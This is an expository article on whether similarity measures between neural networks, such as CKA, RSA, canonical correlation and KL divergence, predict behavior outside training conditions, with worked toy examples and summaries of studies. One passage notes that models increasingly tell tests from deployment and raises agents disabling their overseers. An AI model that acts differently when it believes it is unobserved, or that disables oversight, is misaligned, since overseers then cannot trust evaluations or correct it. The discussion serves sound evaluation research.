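# Which Measures of Similarity Between Minds Predict Behavior Outside Training Conditions

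## Similarity claims and the predictions they are asked to support

Measures of similarity between minds are scores of how alike two systems are, whether they are two neural networks, a network and a person, or two people. One use of such a score is to predict how a system will behave in a situation without testing it there. If people know how one system behaves in that situation, a second system that closely resembles it may behave the same way. Whether this inference holds depends on the kind of resemblance. Most of the evidence comes from artificial neural networks, because researchers can copy them, retrain them and alter their internal workings.

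Matching test scores are the most familiar sign that models are alike, but models with the same score can behave differently on other kinds of input. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 79 small language models that turn English statements into yes/no questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should become "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" All 79 models do this perfectly on new test sentences. But a model could get this score by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because in the training and test sentences these are always the same word. They are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", and on sentences like this the models fall into two groups. One tends to produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the other "Does my dog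 who doesn't sing dance?"

Suppose an engineer has seen one of the 79 models handle such sentences and wants to know whether another will do the same. Both have perfect scores, so the scores are no help. Some other resemblance might be, and there are five to consider:

- The systems may have similar internal representations, so that inputs which lie close together inside one also lie close together inside the other.
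- They may give the same outputs, down to making the same mistakes.
- They may share a mechanism, which means that they reach their answers through the same intermediate steps.
- They may have a common origin in the same architecture, starting weights or training data.
- They may have the same goals or dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter users or to seek power.

Two minds can be alike in one of these ways and different in another. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models may behave identically even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on a brittle shortcut.

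### How a network acquires its behavior

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many such steps the network performs the task. Whatever rule it follows lies somewhere in the weights, and nobody wrote it by hand.

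A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the representations of many inputs as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The order of the columns is usually arbitrary, so comparing two networks' tables cell by cell would mean little. Scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compare how the inputs relate to one another within each table.

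Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Matching outputs, however, do not guarantee matching representations.

Developers usually train large models in stages. Pretraining on an enormous and varied body of text, images or other data produces a general-purpose base model. For leading systems, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning then adapts the base model to a purpose by training it further on a narrower set of examples or with rewards for desirable outputs. Because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, two models fine-tuned from the same base share most of their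 training history.

Chance also influences which rule a model learns. Before training starts, a random number generator sets the starting weights and shuffles the order of the examples. The seed is that random choice of starting weights, data order or both. Li and colleagues' 79 question-forming models share an architecture and a training objective and differ essentially only in seed, and that difference was enough to lead them toward different rules.

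Distillation deliberately makes a student model similar to a teacher model by training it to imitate the teacher, usually its outputs and sometimes its representations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The student then agrees with the teacher on the material it copied, but this doesn't show how far they agree on other material.

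### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it differs from that data in some systematic way. The change from one to the other is called a distribution shift. Even a completely new sentence is in-distribution if the process that generated the training sentences could also have generated it.

In *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2026), networks estimate a property of the early universe from simulated data. Networks trained on two simulators had an average squared error of 0.02 on new data from those simulators and 0.17 on data from others. Adding a third simulator to the training set reduced the error on data from other simulators only to 0.13. The simulators all model the same universe in different ways, and the networks had come to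 depend on the particular ways used by the simulators they trained on.

Shifts can be much smaller than that. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked a language model whether an item's price fell between two bounds, then replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The numerical comparison stayed the same, but accuracy dropped. Pretraining data covers so much that it is hard to say what is unfamiliar to a language model. Huang and colleagues treated words and values that are frequent in such data as in-distribution, and treated departures from them that lowered accuracy as shifts.

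Other shifts introduce inputs on which two rules that both fit the training data give different answers. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing marks, so a network could get every label right by checking the nesting or by only counting the marks. The two rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each mark but is not properly nested. All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, but on strings where the rules disagree, their answers ranged from pure counting to almost perfect nesting.

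### Four things one might want to predict

Whether one model will act like another can be a question about averages. Someone choosing among models may only want to know how often each will be right on data unlike its training data. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, examined 100 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. Accuracy on one out-of-distribution test ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. A measure that identified the more accurate copies in advance would be useful even if it couldn't predict how a copy would handle any single sentence.

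Predicting the answer to a particular input is harder, because two models with the same average accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) gives a formula for the least they can agree. If both models have accuracy x, they must give the same answer on at least a fraction 2x − 1 of the items, or the minimum is zero if that number is negative. For example, two models with 90 percent accuracy each miss a tenth of the items, so they still agree on 80 percent if they miss different ones. At 60 percent accuracy, the minimum is 20 percent.

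Similarity scores can be higher on inputs where models give different answers than on inputs where they agree. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found this pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using measures that compare whole sets of representations. Only a measure based on each image's ten nearest neighbors gave slightly higher scores on the images where the models agreed.

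Similarity claims are also used to predict the effect of further training. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after its release, so the version compared today may not exist next year. Matching outputs are weak evidence that two models will respond alike to more training, because training changes the weights, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. A network can also keep changing after its test score stabilizes. In the parentheses experiment, the networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after their accuracy on familiar strings had leveled off, so a comparison made when accuracy leveled off could have missed this change.

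The hardest target is behavior in a situation nobody can rehearse safely, such as what an AI agent does once it can disable the people or programs that oversee it. Developers can simulate the situation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. Two systems might agree on every simulated test partly because both recognize it as a test. People are also most tempted here to reason from an AI's similarity to humans, though they dispute how alien its motives might be. Researchers can check predictions about the other three targets by waiting for the outcome. For this one, they have to argue from how well a measure predicted behavior in substitute situations, and the strength of that argument depends on how closely those situations resemble the real one.

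### Scoring a prediction

Studies of average accuracy mostly report rank correlation, which asks whether two quantities put the same items in the same order. Ding and colleagues laid out a procedure for applying it to similarity measures. They collect a set of models and pick a reference, normally the one with the highest accuracy on the task of interest. For every other model they compute its distance from the reference according to the similarity measure, and also the gap in accuracy. A good measure should give large distances where the gaps are large. Here is an invented example with four models:

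| Model | Distance from reference | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 9 |
| D | 0.3 | 5 |
| E | 0.4 | 20 |

Four models make six pairs. In five of the pairs, the model with the larger distance also has the larger gap, while C and D are in reversed order. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in matching order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho, the other common rank correlation, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks and is 0.8 for the same table. Both range from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders, with values near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Both depend only on order, so neither would change if E's gap were 60 points instead of 20.

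Ding and colleagues expect even a good measure to score well below 1, because a distance reflects every way in which two models differ, while a test picks up one of them. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) still uses the procedure, applying it to 100 language models that combine ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. The procedure takes the most accurate model on the new task as the reference, so it can grade a measure only after results from that task are available. An engineer making a forecast without those results would have to choose a reference some other way.

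For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct, the usual metric is AUC-ROC (also written AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases correctly flagged against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging changes. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a predictor gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

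When failures are rare, a predictor with a high AUC-ROC can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a predictor of wrong answers with an AUC-ROC of about 0.9 might, at a reasonable threshold, catch 8 of the 10 but also flag about 150 of the 990 correct answers.

### When a measure supports a prediction

A similarity measure supports a prediction about new conditions if people can compute it without the new inputs, it separates systems that look alike on familiar inputs, and it predicts better than simple baselines.

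A similarity measure used for prediction should not need the new inputs, because anyone who has them can often just run the system on them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a measure that does need them. The paper studies probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a layer's representation, in this case whether a statement is true. A similarity score between probes for two kinds of statement accounted for 96 to nearly 100 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred to the new kind. This score rescales the probes by the spread of the test set's representations, so it may well explain why transfer succeeds, but it can't be computed before the new statements are available. Plain cosine similarity, which compares the probes' directions without that rescaling, accounted for between 1 and 55 percent.

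The 79 question-forming models all have perfect in-distribution accuracy, so a useful similarity measure must separate models that look alike. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement on familiar inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy. In a toy example from Lee and colleagues, every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" is then indistinguishable on that data from one that responds to "male", and a measure that treats them as the same will miss how their responses differ when the input is a female doctor. A measure can also be too sensitive, so Ding and colleagues ask that it respond to changes that affect behavior and not to changes that don't.

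Some baselines are easy to compute but can be surprisingly hard to beat, including in-distribution accuracy, the model's confidence in its answer, and its training settings. For the parentheses networks, Li and colleagues tried to predict which ones would follow the nesting rule, using only the networks' internal activity on familiar strings. They fitted the predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120. Two predictors based on attention, the component that sets how much weight each symbol in the string receives, reached AUC-ROC values of 0.85 and 0.88. A baseline that used only three training settings (the number of layers, the number of attention units per layer and the strength of a penalty on large weights) reached 0.95.

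The order reversed when the test networks came from a combination of depth and penalty that was absent from the fitting data. The baseline fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the two internal predictors stayed at 0.73 and 0.75. The internal evidence was therefore worth collecting only for new combinations, since the combination itself was the better predictor when it had appeared in the fitting data.

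## Why agreement on training data leaves other behavior open

The 79 question-forming models had the same test scores but followed different rules. Two networks can even have identical internal activity on every familiar input and still behave differently on a new one. This can happen in networks with only one hidden unit.

### Two networks that match on every training input

Suppose an input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the correct output is x₁. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. Networks A and B each compute one intermediate number, called a hidden unit, and copy it to the output. The hidden unit equals x₁ in A and x₁ + 5x₂ in B.

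| Input | Hidden unit and output of A | Hidden unit and output of B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 6 |

The term 5x₂ is zero on every training input, so A and B have the same hidden activity and the same outputs. Any score that compares activations or outputs, including CKA, is therefore at its maximum on the training data. But on the input (1, 1), A outputs 1 and B outputs 6.

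More training data of the form (x₁, 0) would not distinguish A from B, and neither would a more sensitive score, because the two networks' activity is identical on those inputs. The match in training also doesn't limit how much their outputs can differ on other inputs. If B's weight on x₂ were 1,000 instead of 5, B would still match A just as well in training but would output 1,001 on (1, 1).

For any function, one can construct another that gives the same outputs on all the training inputs but different outputs elsewhere, by adding a term that is zero on the training inputs. Large trained models can differ in this way, and so can reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behavior during training.

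### The set of all optimal weights

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which a two-layer linear network can solve a task. Such a network multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁ to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output, which is W₂W₁x. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the weights give the lowest possible squared error exactly when

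W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx

Here Σxx holds the average product of each pair of input coordinates over the training data, and Σyx holds the average product of each output with each input coordinate. In the example, the only nonzero entry of Σxx is s, the average of x₁². With W₂ = 1 and W₁ = (1, c), both sides of the equation equal (s, 0) for any value of c, so A, with c = 0, and B, with c = 5, are both optimal.

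Braun and colleagues divide the space of inputs into three kinds of direction:

- Relevant directions vary in the training data and affect the correct output.
- Irrelevant directions vary in the training data but don't affect the correct output.
- Unobserved directions never appear in the training data.

The task constrains W₁ in relevant directions. It leaves W₁ nearly free in irrelevant directions, because W₂ can cancel whatever they add to the hidden layer, and completely free in unobserved directions. In the example, x₂ is unobserved, so B can have any weight on it. If x₂ varied during training while the target stayed x₁, x₂ would be irrelevant and B would make errors. A network could still have x₁ + 5x₂ as a hidden unit, but it would need another unit equal to x₂ so that the output layer could subtract 5x₂.

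The weights can also vary in the relevant directions without changing the network's output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives the output W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x for every input, including those outside the training data. But the hidden representation of each input changes from h to Qh. A rotation preserves the distances between these representations, while a Q that stretches some directions more than others changes them.

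For instance, suppose three inputs have hidden representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbor of (0, 0) is (1, 0). If Q multiplies the first hidden unit by 4 and we divide the output weights on that unit by 4, the network's outputs stay the same. But the representations become (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), so the nearest neighbor of (0, 0) is now (0, 2).

Braun and colleagues used this freedom to find optimal weights for which the hidden representations of a set of items formed the outline of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they also reshaped the hidden activity on 1,024 training images to look like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

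A similarity score can therefore mislead in both directions. A and B behave differently outside training even though their representations in training are identical. A network's Q-transformed copy has different representations from the original but behaves the same everywhere.

Two networks that compute the same function can still behave differently after further training. A copy of A whose hidden unit is 10x₁ and whose output weight is 0.1 computes the same function as A. When gradient descent takes one small step toward a new target, the change in the function is proportional to the sum of the squares of the two weights. That sum is 1² + 1² = 2 for A and 10² + 0.1² = 100.01 for the copy, so the copy's behavior changes about 50 times as much. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the same point about fine-tuning language models.

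### What noise and small weights pin down

Separately trained networks often end up with similar representations, which is puzzling if hidden geometry can vary so freely. Braun and colleagues looked for extra requirements that would explain the similarity. They call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its geometry, and task-agnostic if the geometry depends on which set of optimal weights the network has.

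Requiring robustness to input noise (small random changes to the inputs) or low generalization error (low error on a second dataset) does not favor one hidden geometry over another. Both properties depend on the weights only through the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged.

Robustness to parameter noise (small random changes to the weights) makes representations task-specific. The expected error under such noise grows with the size of the hidden activity and the output weights. The solutions that minimize this error therefore have the smallest combined size of the two, and they all share the same geometry up to rotation and reflection. Requiring the smallest total weights also fixes the geometry, though the resulting geometry can differ.

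None of this yet settles what a network does with unobserved inputs. Working that out from the formulas of Braun and colleagues gives a different pattern:

| Added requirement | Fixes hidden geometry on training inputs? | Fixes outputs in unobserved directions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Low error on a second dataset | No | Only in directions that dataset covers |
| Robustness to input noise | No | Yes |
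| Robustness to parameter noise | Yes | No |
| Smallest total weights | Yes | Yes |

Requiring robustness to parameter noise makes hidden representations comparable across networks, but it can leave their behavior on new inputs entirely open. It doesn't distinguish network A from network B, because x₂ is 0 in training and disturbing its weight has no effect. Requiring robustness to input noise favors A, because the noise puts small random values into x₂, which B multiplies by 5 and A ignores. Requiring small weights also favors A, since its squared weights add up to 2 and B's to 27.

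Braun and colleagues saw related effects in nonlinear networks when they trained eight digit classifiers and changed their weights in ways that preserved the outputs. Changes in unobserved input directions made the networks more fragile under input noise but not under parameter noise. Rescaling hidden units, or adding units with no influence on the output, made them more fragile under parameter noise but not under input noise. In their simulations with linear networks, how well one network's hidden activity predicted another's depended more on which of these requirements the two satisfied than on whether they computed the same function.

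### Close outputs, distant representations

Trained models almost never agree exactly. The usual measure of how closely they agree is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that two models assign to output y. The KL divergence is the sum over all outputs of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and researchers average it over inputs from the data distribution. Each term is weighted by p(y), so outputs that are improbable under p count for little. If one of two possible outputs has probability one in a million under p and one in a thousand under q, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 1,000, but the divergence is only about 0.001.

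*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that if two distributions over text are close enough in KL divergence, no test on the text can tell them apart by more than a small margin. This guarantee does not by itself show that the models producing the text have similar representations.

A theorem gives some reason for this hope. In language models and many classifiers, the last hidden layer turns an input x into a vector f(x). Each possible output y has a vector g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs and outputs, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

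Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that models whose distributions match only approximately need not have linearly related representations. For any KL divergence above zero, two models can be at least that close and still have representations that are far from linearly related.

The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, with the output vectors as arrows pointing in different directions from a center and the inputs for each label clustered around that label's arrow. The second model has the same arrows in a different order around the center, and each cluster moves with its arrow. Every input is still at the same angle to its own label's arrow, so the most probable label is the same in both models. But the labels have different neighbors, so the runners-up are different. If the new order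 is chosen well, no linear transformation can turn one arrangement into the other. As all the arrows are lengthened, the top label takes nearly all the probability and the runners-up shrink toward zero. The KL divergence between the models shrinks with them, even though the input representations don't move.

When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the arrows from 3 to 18 in a simulation of this construction, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of representations are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

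Training can produce a similar rearrangement without anyone constructing it. In two image classifiers trained with two-dimensional representations, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The models had almost the same test loss, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they illustrate the rearrangement but not the full theorem.

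Models that are close under a stricter distance do have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues compare the logarithms of the models' output probabilities, rescale them, and measure how much the difference between the models varies across inputs and across outputs. A drop from one in a thousand to one in a million is a large change on a logarithmic scale, so improbable outputs count fully. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. That measure is close to 1 for unrelated representations, so with 50 dimensions the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.01. None of their trained image classifiers were close enough for the bound to apply.

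*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, uses a simpler distance. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model converts to probabilities, and the logit distance is the root of the average squared difference between two models' logits. A small logit distance also guarantees that the models' representations are nearly linearly related. KL divergence can bound the logit distance if no probability falls below some minimum τ, but the bound is weak. With τ at one in a thousand, a KL divergence of 0.0001 still allows a logit distance of more than 4.

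This matters for distillation, which commonly trains the student to minimize KL divergence from the teacher. The follow-up tested this on images of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attribute values, such as a particular crest color. A linear classifier could identify the attribute from the teacher's representations 92 percent of the time. A student trained on KL divergence named the bird's class correctly 93 percent of the time, slightly better than the teacher, but a linear classifier could identify the attribute from its representations only 6 percent of the time, where chance is 3 percent. A student trained on a version of the logit distance named the class correctly 92 percent of the time, and the attribute could be identified from its representations 75 percent of the time. The KL student would therefore be a worse starting point than the teacher for a new task involving attributes,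 even though its class predictions were slightly better.

Even the stricter distances average over inputs from the data distribution, so an input that never occurs there contributes nothing. Reizinger and colleagues trained small language models on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave them prompts such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule and so never occur in training. They measured how often the models still completed these prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's. After ordinary training, the models did so 44 percent of the time on average, ranging from 34 to 63 percent across 20 seeds. Adding misleading examples of such prompts to the training lowered the figure to 0, and adding helpful ones raised it to 83 percent. The loss on familiar strings was about 0.02 in all three cases.

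### When similar representations do guarantee similar function

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (January 2026), Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. They call two representations similar when each contains all the information about the input that the other contains, and functionally similar for a task when both contain the same information about the correct answer. If the answer depends only on the input, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The converse fails because two networks can keep everything the task needs and discard different irrelevant details.

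In practice the information has to be usable, meaning that a map from some chosen family, such as rotations or linear transformations, can extract it. A richer family gives higher similarity scores. The guarantee still holds if applying two maps from the family in a row gives another map in the family.

Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image classifiers by stitching, which means passing one network's activity through a small trained map into the later layers of another. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the chance that the stitched network kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also kept that much accuracy.

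This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that the same representations can support different functions, mostly because the two papers use "function" differently. Suppose two networks both have x₁ as their hidden unit, and one outputs x₁ while the other outputs −x₁. Braun and colleagues count these as different functions, but Almudévar and Ortega count the networks as functionally similar because a suitable output layer could get the same answers from either. Almudévar and Ortega's guarantee covers what someone could read out of a representation, while predicting behavior also requires knowing what the network does with it.

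"Similar representations" also has more than one meaning. Stretching the hidden layer by Q changes its geometry, but Q is invertible, so a linear map can undo the change. The shuffled clusters of Nielsen and colleagues are not similar if only linear maps are allowed, but a nonlinear map could move each cluster back to its old place. Their theorem also concerns what outputs imply about representations, rather than what representations imply about outputs, so the two results don't conflict.

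The 2026 guarantee does not ensure that A and B stay similar outside the training data either. On training inputs both hidden units equal x₁, so each can be recovered from the other, and both are equally good for any task based on x₁, such as deciding whether it is positive. Once x₂ varies, A's hidden unit contains no information about it, and x₁ + 5x₂ cannot be calculated from x₁ alone. The theorem is still true, but its condition no longer holds, and this could not be predicted from the training activations. Braun and colleagues' equation has the same restriction, because Σxx and Σyx are averages over the training data.

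### What has to be added

To predict how networks will behave on unfamiliar inputs from how they behave on familiar ones, a forecaster needs an assumption about how networks fill in what the training data don't determine. One candidate is a shared inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) gives an example in which three voters a, b and c each vote +1 or −1 and a network learns to output the majority. In the training data, at least one of a and b always votes +1. The term (1 − a)(1 − b) is therefore always zero in training, so a network could add any multiple of it without changing its training outputs.

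The paper shows that certain networks tend toward the solution of lowest degree, the one whose terms multiply the fewest votes together. The usual formula for the majority, (a + b + c − abc)/2, multiplies three votes, but (a + b + 2c − ac − bc)/2 gives the same outputs on all the training votes and never multiplies more than two. When a and b vote −1 and c votes +1, this lower-degree formula gives +1, although the majority is −1. Two networks with this bias would both give the same wrong answer, and someone who knew about the bias could predict it. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the analysis to inputs with more than two possible values.

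A different kind of system may not have the same bias. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (2024) compares polynomial regression with a neural network when part of the input range is missing from training. The polynomial did well on much of the missing part, while the network failed completely.

Noise in training can also narrow the possibilities. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a small random batch of examples. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) argues that the resulting noise acts like a penalty on large gradients. The paper studies deep linear networks trained on different invertible transformations of the same inputs. Almost all the optimal solutions have unaligned representations, but the solutions that minimize the penalty have the same representation at every layer, up to rotation and scale. *Neural Thermodynamics*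 (2025) reports this alignment between two six-layer networks trained separately on transformed images of digits. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the errors left after training are unrelated to the inputs. The noise also wouldn't narrow the choice between A and B, because the gradient for the weight on x₂ is zero on every training example.

Knowing where two networks started can help predict their behavior on new inputs when comparing their activity on training inputs cannot. Gradient descent changes the weight on x₂ in proportion to x₂, which is 0 throughout training, so the weight keeps its starting value unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, shrinks it. If A and B learned by plain gradient descent, B's weight on x₂ is 5 because it started at 5. Had they started from the same weights and trained in small steps on the same data, they would have given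 the same output on (1, 1). *On Optimal Interpolation In Linear Regression* (2021) describes a less artificial case, in which the same algorithm reaches two exact fits to the training data from different starting points, and one fit can be arbitrarily worse than the other on new data.

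## How representational similarity is computed and what it ignores

Researchers have more than 30 measures of how similar two networks' representations are. Some of the best known are representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance. Two networks can be a perfect match on one measure and score zero on another, because each measure ignores some differences between representations and counts others.

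### From activations to a score

The first steps are the same for all four. A researcher chooses n inputs, runs both networks on them and records the activations of one layer in each. This produces a table X for the first network and a table Y for the second, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The rows must be in the same order in both tables. The researcher then usually centers the tables by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column.

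Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came out of neuroscience. It measures how far apart each pair of inputs is in X, which gives a list of n(n − 1)/2 distances, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

Klabunde and colleagues describe RSA as a framework because researchers can choose both the distance measure and the type of correlation. The version below uses straight-line distances and Spearman's rank correlation.

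Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities. In its linear version, the similarity of two inputs is their dot product: multiply their activations neuron by neuron and add up the results. If K holds the dot products between the centered rows of X, and L holds those for Y, then

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over every entry of the tables. The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

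Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = max over w and v of corr(Xw, Yv)

It then finds the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and repeats this until it has as many pairs as the narrower layer has neurons. A common overall score is the average of ρ₁, ρ₂ and the rest.

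Procrustes distance turns one set of representations to fit the other as well as possible and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖XR − Y‖

R can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A distance of 0 means a perfect match. If the researcher first rescales both tables to size 1, the largest possible distance is √2 (about 1.41).

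| Change to one network's representations | RSA | Linear CKA | CCA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons, rotate or reflect | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Shift every input by the same amount | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores after centering |
| Multiply every activation by the same positive number | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores after rescaling |
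| Stretch some directions more than others | Counts | Counts | Ignores | Counts |

### One function, four scores

The last row of the table matters most for predicting behavior, because a later layer can completely undo a stretch. For example, two networks with two hidden units each receive the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Network C passes the coordinates on unchanged and outputs their sum. Network D multiplies the first coordinate by 10, then divides it by 10 at the readout before adding the two coordinates. Both networks output x₁ + x₂ for every possible input.

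The hidden activations already average zero, so centering changes nothing. These are the dot products, with C's value first and D's second:

| | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 / 100 | −1 / −100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 / −100 | 1 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | −1 / −1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −1 / −1 | 1 / 1 |

Multiplying C's entries by D's gives 100 in four cells and 1 in four others, for a total of 404. The squared entries add up to 8 for C and 40,004 for D. Linear CKA is therefore 404 / (√8 × √40,004), or about 0.71, although the networks compute the same function. The other scores don't agree with it or with each other:

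| Score | C compared with D | Value for a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 1 |
| RSA | 0 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, after rescaling | 0.67 | 0 |

RSA is zero because of the two pairs of opposite inputs. In C, these pairs tie for most distant. In D, one is the most distant pair and the other is the closest, so their contributions to the rank correlation cancel.

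Another network, E, keeps 10x₁ and discards x₂. E can't compute the sum, because the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) produce identical activity in it. But the CKA between D and E is 0.99995, so anyone using CKA to find a substitute for D would choose E over C, even though only C computes the same function as D.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for comparing networks and showed where this behavior comes from. Linear CKA resembles CCA but weights each match between a direction in one network and a direction in the other in proportion to the variance along both. The first coordinate has 100 times as much variance as the second in D, so it contributes 400 of the 404 in the comparison with C. Directions with little variance barely affect the score, even if the output depends on them. Ding and colleagues found the same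 insensitivity in real networks.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that is sensitive to stretching, because scores that ignore it can fail to tell layers apart. If each layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, then, barring exact redundancies, some invertible linear map carries any set of activations onto any other, so CCA rates every pair of such layers as a perfect match. They also point out that training depends on scale, as with the rescaled copy of network A.

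The main test used ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3 percent of the time, while CCA and its variants did so between 1.4 and 15.1 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, where every measure did reasonably well. High-variance directions evidently carry consistent information about a layer's position in a network. That makes CKA useful for matching layers, but it doesn't show that those directions determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

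### Moving a single point

A single unusual input can also supply most of the variance. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when one of two identical sets of n representations has a single point moved very far away. The score approaches

(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

Here ‖x‖ is the point's original distance from the center, and D estimates how many dimensions the original representations occupy. For points spaced evenly around a circle, the middle factor is 1 and D is 2. The limit is 0.47 with 4 points and 0.00014 with 10,000, even though 9,999 of them haven't moved relative to one another. Once the outlier is far enough away, nearly all the variance lies along the line between it and the other points, and the difference between that point and the rest was a tiny part of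 the original geometry.

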